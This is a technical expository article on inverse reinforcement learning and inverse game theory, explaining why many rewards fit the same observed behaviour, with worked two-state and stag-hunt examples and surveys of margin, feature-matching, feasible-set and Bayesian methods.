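# Inverse reinforcement learning and the identifiability of the reward or equilibrium behind observed play

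## The inverse problem: from observed behaviour to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that maximises the total. In the inverse problem, an observer starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Inverse game theory is the same problem with several agents who respond to one another. Biologists have used the approach to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can score, such as cleaning a table. Many different rewards usually explain the same behaviour equally well, and collecting more of that behaviour does not help to distinguish between them.

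The inverse problem is older than machine learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law, a rule that sets a machine's controls from its current state, and looked for every performance index that the law optimises. For linear systems with one control and quadratic costs, he found an exact test of whether a stable law is optimal for some such cost. Economists met a similar problem in studying consumer demand. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases, an approach known as revealed preference, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out when a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace a version with choices over time to Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand. Russell (1998), in *Learning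 Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. Two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell began work on the problem for games in 2011 and extended it in *Computational Rationalization* (2018), and Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers introduced inverse game theory under that name in 2015.

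### One agent

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition law P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent receives a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. Its behaviour is a policy π(a|s), the probability with which it takes each action in each state, and it aims at a high expected value of the discounted total

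r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, is the weight on a reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total from state s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy after that:

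Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. A policy is optimal if in every state it takes only actions with the highest action value. Its value then satisfies V(s) = max Q(s,a), the Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution.

Suppose a world has two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and move. Staying keeps the agent in its current state, and moving takes it to the other. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees the agent move from L to R and then stay there. Suppose also that the reward, which we call the place reward, gives 1 for every action taken in R and 0 for every action taken in L. Staying in R for ever is then worth 10, and moving there from L is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step in L before moving is worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving R and coming straight back is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than 10.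 The observed policy is therefore optimal under the place reward.

Some papers, including *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), also let the reward depend on the next state. This matters only when the transition law changes, because under a fixed law the observer can average over the next states to get an equivalent r(s,a).

An exact maximiser typically has one best action in each state. It keeps to that action while the reward changes a little, and then at some point switches outright, so its behaviour carries rather little information about how much better one action is than another. For this reason Cao and colleagues study a noisily optimal agent, whose definition needs the notion of entropy. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69,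 if it splits evenly between two actions. A noisily optimal agent maximises the discounted total of reward plus λ times entropy, where λ is its noise level. The result is the softmax policy

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ),

with the sum over all available actions b, and with the entropy of later choices counted into Q. If one of two actions is better by 1, the agent takes it with probability 0.73 at λ = 1 and with probability above 0.9999 at λ = 0.1. As λ falls to 0 the agent becomes an exact maximiser.

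Choices can look random to an observer even when the agent does not choose at random. Rawat and Rust (2026) obtain the same formula for people who maximise exactly but respond partly to circumstances the observer cannot see, provided these hidden influences follow a particular distribution. Their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers the problem's parallel histories in economics and machine learning.

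### Several agents

In a one-shot game every player picks an action without knowing the others' picks, and each receives a payoff that depends on all of them. A payoff table lists the results. In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and each may go after a hare instead:

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **One plays Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
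| **One plays Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the common version a lone hare hunter still eats. Here every mismatch pays 0, which keeps the arithmetic short.

A strategy gives the probability that a player takes each action, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both hunters playing Stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. Both playing Hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each hunter plays Stag with probability 1/4. Against a partner who plays Stag with probability p, Stag earns 3p on average and Hare earns 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/4, so neither hunter gains by changing strategy alone. Each earns only 3/4 on average, which is less than the 1 each would earn if both played Hare.

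Players can also coordinate. Waugh and colleagues use the image of a traffic light, a trusted device that draws an outcome from a joint distribution of play and tells each player only their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains, on average, by departing from the action recommended to them. Suppose a coin toss sends the hunters to both Stag or both Hare. Each hunter does best to follow either recommendation, since disobeying it yields 0, and the hunters receive 2 each on average. No pair of independent strategies produces this pattern, because hunters who randomise separately will sometimes mismatch.

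Regret is what a player could have gained by a given deviation, and it measures how far play is from equilibrium. When one hunter plays Stag and the other Hare, the stag hunter could have gained 1 by switching and the hare hunter 3. In a correlated equilibrium, the expected regret is zero or negative for every deviation, including deviations that depend on the recommendation. Waugh and colleagues treat low regret in games as the counterpart of high reward for a single agent.

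In a Markov game, play unfolds over time, the next state depends on the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own reward. If all but one of the agents hold their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a set of policies, each optimal in the decision process that the other agents' policies create.

### What the observer knows

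An observer can estimate a policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues point out that these frequencies converge to π(a|s), and similar counts to the transition law, as long as every state and action keeps recurring. A noisily optimal agent tries every action, so it meets this condition in any world where each state is reachable from every other. An exact maximiser may not. In the two-state world, it moves from L to R once and stays there, so the observer never sees what moving out of R would do.

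In the ideal form of the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy in every state, the transition law and the discount factor, and lacks only the reward. In the version for games, the observer knows the players' strategies, or the joint distribution of their play, and lacks the payoffs. Any remaining ambiguity is therefore not due to a lack of data.

Even this observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's reward produces its behaviour. For one agent, the model might be exact maximisation, or noisy optimality with a known λ. For several agents, it is usually some kind of equilibrium. A game can have more than one equilibrium, so an observer who wants to predict play also has to know which one the players will be in. A reward rationalises the behaviour if the assumed kind of agent would behave that way under it, and the feasible set contains all the rewards or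 payoffs that rationalise the behaviour. For an exact maximiser, this set always includes the all-zero reward, which makes every action equally good.

Theorists describe the size of the feasible set by what remains undetermined about the reward. For instance, a reward is identified up to an added constant if perfect knowledge of the behaviour determines it except for a number added to every r(s,a). In the two-state world, adding 5 to every reward raises every discounted total by 50 and changes no decision, so nobody can learn that constant from behaviour there.

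### Fit, choice and use

Inferring rewards from behaviour raises three questions that are easy to confuse: which rewards fit the behaviour, which of them the observer should choose, and whether that choice matters for the observer's intended use.

Once the observer has chosen a behavioural model, whether a reward fits the observed behaviour is a mathematical question. The place reward fits the two-state agent, and so does a rather different one, the action reward, which gives 1 for moving out of L, 1 for staying in R, and 0 otherwise. Under the action reward, the observed policy receives 1 at every step from either starting state, 10 in total, and any departure from the policy forfeits that step's reward.

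Choosing between the two requires a selection principle, a rule for picking one member of the feasible set. The rule has to come from outside the observed behaviour, because that behaviour is the same under both. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, instead estimate the whole set of payoffs consistent with the observed behaviour and leave the selection to whoever uses the estimate, such as an auction designer.

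The choice of reward may also not matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition, which is that any two rewards that would have produced the same data must also give the same result in the intended use. For example, an observer who wants a policy can pick any reward in the feasible set if all of them lead to the same policy.

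Imitation in the same setting comes close to meeting this condition. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Skalse and Abate likewise find that under the standard behavioural models the ambiguity does no harm as long as the learnt reward is used only in the environment where it was learnt. This cannot extend to every reward that merely fits the behaviour, because an agent trained on the zero reward could do anything. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, in Google Maps, is probably close to imitation in the same setting, since most roads stay the same from one week to the next. Google Maps fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the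 model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Predicting behaviour in a changed setting is harder, because the two rewards can predict different behaviour there even though both fitted the old behaviour perfectly. Suppose the controls in L are swapped, so that "stay" takes the agent to R and "move" leaves it in L. Under the place reward, the agent will choose "stay", go to R and remain there. Under the action reward, it will choose "move" at every step and remain in L forever, since that is worth 10 and going to R is worth only 9.

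Economists care about this case because it is the one governments ask about. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades, where assessing the tax's effect requires knowing investors' preferences and not only their present policy.

Rawat and Rust describe an empirical example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do, so Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what would happen under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This forecast is only as reliable as the estimated preferences. If other preferences fit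 the same data equally well but imply different responses to taxes, the data give no reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

Some observers want the reward itself, to learn what the agent wants. Skalse and Abate write mainly with this purpose in mind, and it requires more than an inferred reward that reproduces the behaviour. The two-state agent may like being in R, or it may like pressing particular buttons. A helper who moves it from L to R raises its discounted total from 9 to 10 if the place reward is the true one, but leaves the total at 10 if the action reward is.

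## All the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal

The feasible set has a short description when the agent maximises exactly. Ng and Russell gave this description in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for rewards that depend only on the state, and it follows from the Bellman equation in a few lines.

### The Ng–Russell condition

Label the actions so that a₁ is the one the agent takes in each state. Let the vector r hold the reward of each state, let the matrix P₁ hold the transition probabilities under the observed actions, and let P_a hold those under some alternative a. The value of the observed policy is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, V = r + γP₁V. Solving for V gives

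V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. To test whether the policy is optimal, it is enough to check an agent that departs from it once and then returns to it, because V satisfies the Bellman equation if no such departure gains anything. The reward of the current state is the same whatever the agent does there, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives one inequality for every state and every alternative:

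(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so its entry for two states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. Each inequality compares the visits that follow the observed action with those that follow the alternative, and weights the difference by the rewards.

In the two-state world, let x be the reward in L and y the reward in R. Under the observed policy, an agent that starts in L makes 1 visit to L and 9 discounted visits to R, and an agent that starts in R makes 10 discounted visits to R. In both states the observed action leads to R and the alternative leads to L, so the observed action gives one more visit to R and one fewer to L. Both inequalities therefore reduce to y ≥ x. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can learn only that R is at least as good as L, not how much better it is.

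These inequalities are all linear with zero on one side, so the feasible set is a cone, so it contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two. It includes the zero reward and every other constant reward, because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) from any starting state, and a constant reward therefore gives every policy the same value. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but this achieves little, because any reward that meets the requirement still meets it when multiplied by an arbitrarily small positive number.

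How much the cone contains besides constants depends on the policy. Suppose the agent alternated between L and R at every step. The condition at L would require R to be worth at least as much as L, and the condition at R would require the opposite, so x = y. The only state-only rewards that fit are therefore constant, and they give the agent no reason to prefer this policy to any other. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate such problems from those in which some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than every alternative. They also list a case in which only the zero reward fits, but that case cannot arise, because every constant reward fits any policy.

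### When actions carry rewards

If the reward may depend on the action, the restless agent is easy to explain, because it might simply be rewarded for moving. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, with rewards of this kind, every policy in every environment is optimal under some reward, and that a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one. An observer who allows such rewards can therefore never find that no reward fits, and finding one that fits is no evidence that the agent has goals in any interesting sense.

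The two-state world now has four unknown rewards. The observed policy is worth 10·r(R,stay) from R, and r(L,move) + 9·r(R,stay) from L. Staying in L for one step and then following the policy must not be worth more than moving at once, and leaving R must not be worth more than staying there. Written out, these requirements are

r(L,stay) ≤ 0.1·r(L,move) + 0.9·r(R,stay)

r(R,move) ≤ 1.9·r(R,stay) − 0.9·r(L,move).

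The rewards for the two actions the agent takes can be any numbers, while the rewards for the other two have an upper bound but no lower bound.

The general case has the same form, and it yields a recipe for every reward in the feasible set. Choose any value V(s) for each state. Choose a gap g(s,a) for each action, which is the amount the agent would lose by taking it once. The gap must be zero for actions the agent takes and zero or more for the rest. Then set

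r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − g(s,a).

The rewards produced by these choices of values and gaps are exactly the rewards under which the policy is optimal. The place reward comes from values of 9 in L and 10 in R with both gaps at 0.9. The action reward comes from values of 10 in both states with both gaps at 1.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

An environment with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. If the agent takes one action in each state, the recipe uses n freely chosen values and n(k − 1) gaps, which the observer knows only to be nonnegative.

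Changing the values while keeping the gaps amounts to potential shaping. Take any function h of the state and add γ·h(next state) − h(current state) to the reward. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are

γh(s₁) − h(s₀) + γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁) + γ³h(s₃) − γ²h(s₂) + …

Each h after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except −h(s₀). Shaping therefore shifts the total from a given starting state by the same amount for every policy, which leaves the differences between policies unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. For example, adding 5 is the same as shaping with h = −50 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5.

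Multiplying the reward by a positive number scales values and gaps by the same factor, so it also leaves every comparison unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that, for rewards of the form r(s,a) under a fixed transition law, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping and positive scaling.

The place reward and the action reward are such a pair. Multiplying the place reward by 10/9 raises both gaps to 1, and shaping the result with h(L) = 0 and h(R) = 10/9 gives exactly the action reward. The two rewards therefore rank every pair of policies the same way in the original two-state world. This agreement ends when the controls in L are swapped, because the action reward is given for pressing "move", whereas the shaping term is given for arriving in R, and these were the same event only under the old controls.

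The gaps are the other, more damaging source of ambiguity. If we lower r(R,move) in the place reward from 1 to −5, the observed policy is still optimal, because −5 is far below the ceiling of 1.9. For an agent that starts in L, moving back and forth for ever falls in value from about 4.7 to about −23.7, while staying in L for ever is still worth 0. The change reverses the ranking of these two policies, and we cannot tell which ranking is right from behaviour that includes neither.

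Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that shaping and positive scaling preserve optimal policies, and that any other change may lead to suboptimal ones unless one assumes something further about the decision process. Their theorem concerns changes that are safe when the transition law is unknown. Here the observer knows the law, so other changes can also be safe, such as lowering r(R,move) to −5. If the two controls in R were swapped, so that "move" kept the agent there, the same penalty would make the agent leave the state that the place reward favours. The gaps describe the extra changes that are safe under one particular law.

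### What optimal behaviour gives away

Whether an observer who sees one optimal policy can recover all of them depends on how the agent breaks ties between equally good actions, as Skalse and Abate show. If the agent always uses every optimal action in a state, an action that never appears there must be strictly worse, so its gap must be positive. All the rewards that remain then have the same set of optimal policies. In the state-only version of the two-state world, y ≥ x becomes y > x, which rules out constant rewards.

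If the agent may take just one of its optimal actions, the guarantee fails. An action it never takes may be worse or tied, so constant rewards, under which every policy is optimal, again fit the observed policy. The result therefore relies on the strong assumption that the agent takes every optimal action, but an exact maximiser is indifferent between tied actions and has no reason to take them all.

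Skalse and Abate prove that even the favourable assumption does not recover the ranking of all policies, except in environments with a single state and two actions, where there is only one comparison to make. In every other environment, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but different rankings, although some observed policies do determine the ranking, such as one that shows every action to be optimal in every state. According to Skalse and colleagues, the ranking matters in practice because a learning algorithm often fails to find the best policy, and a reward that is right only about the best policy guarantees nothing about the one the algorithm finds instead. The frequency of a noisily optimal agent's mistakes reveals how much worse the other actions are, but an exact maximiser makes no mistakes, so its behaviour does not reveal this.

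So far the observer has known what the agent would do in every state. Real records usually cover only the states the agent visits, which constrains the reward less but still rules some rewards out. If the agent starts in R and stays there, the observer never sees it in L, so the rewards in L could be almost anything. Suppose staying in L gave a reward of 10 per step, which would make L worth 100. With r(R,stay) = 1, remaining in R is worth only 10, so the agent would leave unless r(R,move) were −80 or less. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards in unvisited states are effectively free, provided that the rewards for entering those states compensate for what the agent could receive from then on.

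### Estimating the whole set

Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by picking the reward that most separates the observed policy from other policies. A more recent approach, developed by Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues in papers of 2021 and 2023, postpones that choice and estimates the feasible set itself. The policy, the transition law and the discount factor uniquely determine this set, so more data should bring the estimate closer to the truth. This is not guaranteed for an estimate of a single reward when many rewards fit equally well.

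The usual measure of how close an estimated set of rewards is to the true set is the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. It is small only if the estimate contains a reward near every reward in the true set and no reward far from the true set. Because cones are unbounded, the comparison also needs a limit on the size of rewards, such as between −1 and 1.

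The recipe with values and gaps shows why such an estimate is possible. Suppose the observer knows the policy but has only an estimate P̂ of the law P. Any reward in the true feasible set can be rebuilt with P̂, using the same values and gaps. The rebuilt reward lies in the estimated set and differs from the original by γ Σ (P̂ − P)V, so a small error in the law produces a small error in the reward. Scaling the rebuilt reward back into the permitted range at most doubles the distance. By the same argument with P and P̂ swapped, every reward in the estimated set is close to one in the true set. If the observer of the two-state world believes that moving out of L fails one time in a hundred, the rebuilt rewards are off by at most about 0.02.

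The number of observations needed follows from the same formula. Errors in estimated probabilities typically shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the distance takes about four times as many. A discount factor γ close to 1 also raises the number needed, because values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) and they multiply a small error in the law into a large one in the reward.

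Komanduru and Honorio bound the number of samples sufficient for an easier task, finding one state-only reward under which the observed policy is optimal. They assume that the observer knows the policy and estimates the transition law. Their bound depends on a margin β, the largest advantage that a reward whose entries have absolute values summing to 1 can give the observed policy over every alternative. The sufficient number of samples grows as d² log(nk)/β², where d is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. For the restless agent, β is zero and no finite sample suffices, because the slightest error in the estimated law can turn a tie into a preference.

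The constants in the bound are very large. The two-state world has d = 1 and β = 1, which is about as easy as the problem gets, but the formula still gives more than seven million samples for 95% confidence. Anyone who knew that the controls were deterministic could learn them from four samples. The formula is much more useful for understanding how difficulty grows than for estimating how many observations a real project needs.

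All of this assumes that the observer knows what every action does. Some observers can find out by experimenting, and David Lindner and colleagues studied in 2022 how they should explore. Others have only a fixed record, and if the agent never chooses "move" in R, more recordings of it would not show where "move" leads from there. Suppose that r(L,move) = 0 and r(R,stay) = 1, as in the place reward. If moving out of R leads to L, r(R,move) can be as high as 1.9. If the control is broken and the agent remains in R, r(R,move) can be at most 1. Values up to 1 therefore fit the observed policy in both cases, while those between 1 and 1.9 fit only if the control works.

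Lazzati and colleagues (2024) study this setting, where the observer has no control over what the data cover, in *Offline Inverse RL* and propose two algorithms. One of them, PIRLO, is deliberately pessimistic about what the data leave open, which controls the inclusion relation between the estimated set of rewards and the true one. For a cautious user this can matter more than a small average error, because discarding the true reward without noticing is worse than keeping some rewards that do not fit.

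### Demonstrators who are not optimal

People who demonstrate a task are rarely optimal at it, but a mistake of known size can narrow the set of feasible rewards.

In the two-state world with r(L,move) = 0 and r(R,stay) = 1, observing the optimal agent shows only that r(R,move) is at most 1.9. Suppose the observer also sees a second demonstrator that starts in L and moves at every step, earning about 4.74 × r(R,move) in total. The best possible total is 9. If the observer knows that this demonstrator falls short of the best by at most 5, then r(R,move) must be at least 0.84, which gives a lower bound on the reward for an action the optimal agent never takes. Riccardo Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the feasible set in this way when an optimal one is also available.

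Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal one. For each demonstrator the observer declares a number ε, an upper limit on how far that person's discounted total falls below the best attainable. A reward is feasible if there is a function v of the state that satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state and action,

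and if every demonstrator's total is within its own ε of v at the start. The inequality forces v to be at least as high as the best attainable value, so nobody can meet the test through an underestimate of what was possible. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which gives ε a fixed scale. With a single demonstrator and ε = 0 this is the ordinary feasible set again. Every condition is linear, so standard software can search the set, and each new demonstrator can only remove rewards from it.

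Kim and colleagues compare this set with the one an optimal demonstrator would have given. They measure the mismatch by the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in this set. They prove that the mismatch is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their ε's are small. It can be small even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, but this requires each seriously wrong reward to conflict with at least one demonstrator whose declared ε is nearly exact. An observer would struggle to check this condition in advance, because it depends on the rewards that the observer is trying to find.

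Their main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They took one reward from the feasible set and computed how much the truly optimal policy would lose under it. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum entropy method, which fits a single reward to the pooled behaviour, it hardly fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. However, an uninformative constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it. Their selection rule avoids constants by choosing rewards that separate the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

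A second experiment, unlike the first, penalises constant rewards. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic tasks with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. They checked how often the learnt model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would score 50%. The feasible-set method scored 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while the maximum entropy method averaged 32%.

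Which rewards the observer keeps depends heavily on the declared ε's, which in practice somebody has to guess. In the two-state example, the restless demonstrator falls 4.26 short of the optimum under the place reward. An observer who declared a limit of 3 instead of 5 would conclude that r(R,move) is at least 1.27 and would rule out the place reward, even if it were the true one. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large limits and lowering them while checking how well the result performs. The constant reward remains however many demonstrators the observer adds, because every policy is optimal under it.

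## Choosing one reward by margin, prior or average

An observer who wants to plan with an inferred reward needs a single reward, but the feasible set is a whole cone of them. As Kim and colleagues point out, a solver given only the feasibility conditions may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. The usual remedy is to add a preference among rewards.

### The largest margin

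To find the reward that most separates the observed policy from its rivals, Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, take the gap in each state between the observed action and the next best one, add up the gaps, and subtract a penalty on the size of the rewards. With the notation of the previous section, they maximise

Σ_s min_a [(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r](s) − c Σ_s |r(s)|

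over the rewards that fit, where c is the penalty weight. They also limit how large each reward may be, because otherwise doubling the reward would double the gaps for ever. The penalty pushes the rewards of most states to zero, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* likens it to the penalties that keep models simple in ordinary supervised learning. The whole problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

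In the two-state world, with reward x in L and y in R, the gap is y − x in both states, so the objective is 2(y − x) − c(|x| + |y|). Suppose every reward must lie between −1 and 1. Each unit by which x falls below zero or y rises above it changes the objective by 2 − c. The solution is therefore x = −1, y = 1 when c is below 2, and the zero reward when c is above 2. If the observer had limited rewards to the range from 0 to 1, a c below 2 would have given x = 0, y = 1, which is the place reward. The bound and the penalty therefore determine whether the agent appears to dislike L, to be neutral about it or to want nothing, even though its behaviour is the same in all these cases.

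With only two states, the choice between the first two answers doesn't affect planning, because every state-only reward with y > x is a positive multiple of the place reward plus a constant. The choice matters once there is a third state, M. Suppose the agent can go from any state to any state and always goes to R. With rewards between −1 and 1, the linear programme gives −1 to both L and M if c is below 1.5, and 0 to both if c is between 1.5 and 3. Either way, L and M get the same reward, although the behaviour doesn't show how the agent compares them. If R later closes, a planner with this reward will be indifferent between L and M, even though the agent may strongly prefer one of them.

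The margin rule suits an agent that maximises its reward exactly, cares about only a few states and loses a lot of reward when it makes a mistake. The observations don't support the last two assumptions. A commuter who slightly prefers one of two roads and always takes it behaves exactly like a commuter who hates the other road, and the rule assigns both of them the strong preference.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

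Abbeel and Ng give an algorithm that imitates a demonstrator without having to recover the true reward. They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features the observer can measure, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of these features, and its value is the sum of those totals with the same weights. Two policies with equal feature expectations are therefore equally good under every reward of this form, including the unknown true one. If the feature expectations differ by at most ε in Euclidean distance, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the policies' values differ by at most ε.

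Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the collection and repeats until the margin is at most ε. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies, which draws one of them with fixed probabilities before the start, has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's.

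In the two-state world, with one feature for being in L and one for being in R, a demonstrator starting in L has feature expectations (1, 9). If the algorithm starts from the policy of staying in L, with expectations (10, 0), the difference is (−9, 9) and the best weights are about (−0.71, 0.71). The optimal policy for these weights goes to R and stays there, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. If it had started from the demonstrator's own policy, the margin would have been zero for every choice of weights, and the algorithm would have stopped without learning anything about the reward, although its guarantee would still have held.

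The number of demonstrations that suffices grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learnt driver 13.3%. Their lane use matched less closely, as the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learnt driver 32%. Abbeel and Ng picked each learnt policy by inspection and had no true reward to score it against.

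The guarantee weakens when the features miss part of the true reward, and the loss grows in proportion to the largest part they miss. The choice of features can also settle a question the observer may have hoped to answer from the behaviour. With features for places, an observer whose controls in L have been swapped will match the totals (1, 9) by going to R. With a separate feature for each action in each state, the demonstrator's totals are 1 for "move" in L and 9 for "stay" in R. No policy can then match them, because pressing "move" now leaves the observer in L.

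### Margins that grow with the mistake

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted robots to plan outdoor routes in the style of a human teacher. They start with example routes, features of the terrain and a loss that measures how far any other route departs from the example. One such loss counts the places that the planner visits and the teacher did not. They then look for the smallest weights on the features that make the example score higher than every other route by at least that route's loss. The required margin is therefore small for routes close to the example and large for very different ones.

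The zero reward can no longer satisfy the conditions, because it gives no margin. In the two-state world, suppose a policy incurs a discounted loss of 1 for every step on which it acts differently from the demonstrator. The conditions then reduce to y − x ≥ 10/9, and the smallest weights that satisfy them are x = −5/9 and y = 5/9. If the observer doubles the loss, the inferred rewards double too, so their size depends on how the observer scores mistakes and doesn't measure how strongly the agent feels.

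There may be no weights that satisfy every condition for real demonstrations, so Ratliff and colleagues allow violations but penalize them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens when people make mistakes or the features leave something out. The restless agent that alternates between L and R is an extreme case, since only constant state rewards fit its behaviour and they give no margin. The method still returns weights, but they depend on which violations incur the smallest penalty.

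Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi trips in Pittsburgh. The predicted routes shared 75.3% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. That is a small gain for the added complexity, although taxi drivers have good reason to take fast routes.

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi and Kim, compares maximum margin planning with a maximum entropy method in a 24 × 24 grid with 36 features and ten short demonstrations. Maximum margin planning produced weights much closer to the true ones, at a distance of 0.85 against 6.05, but its policy fell 10.7 short of the optimum, against 0.3 for maximum entropy. Choi and Kim attribute the poor policy to the small amount of data. The two measures can disagree because the distance between weights includes differences in scale, which change no decisions,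 and can miss small differences that change many. Numerical distance from the true reward is therefore probably a poor way to judge an inferred one.

### A prior over rewards

A Bayesian observer considers many rewards and weights them by plausibility. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) starts from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour. They suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the range for tasks with a few goals. They combine the prior with a likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under each reward. They take the probability of action a in state s to be proportional to exp(α Q*(s,a)), where Q* is the action value for an agent that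 behaves optimally from the next step on, and α represents confidence in the agent's skill. The noisily optimal agent defined earlier is slightly different, because its action values account for its own later randomness.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to give the posterior, the observer's beliefs after seeing the behaviour. For two rewards r and r′ it gives

P(r | data) / P(r′ | data) = [P(data | r) / P(data | r′)] × [P(r) / P(r′)].

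If r and r′ lead to the same behaviour, their likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the data, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. The action reward and the place reward multiplied by 10/9 are such a pair, because they differ only by shaping. An observer who starts out thinking one is three times as likely as the other will still think so after a million observations.

This works only if the likelihood is normalised correctly. Ramachandran and Amir write the normalising factor as a constant, but it depends on the reward. Taken literally, their formula would favour rewards with a large constant added, because the constant raises every Q*. Choi and Kim divide by the sum over the available actions, so an added constant cancels.

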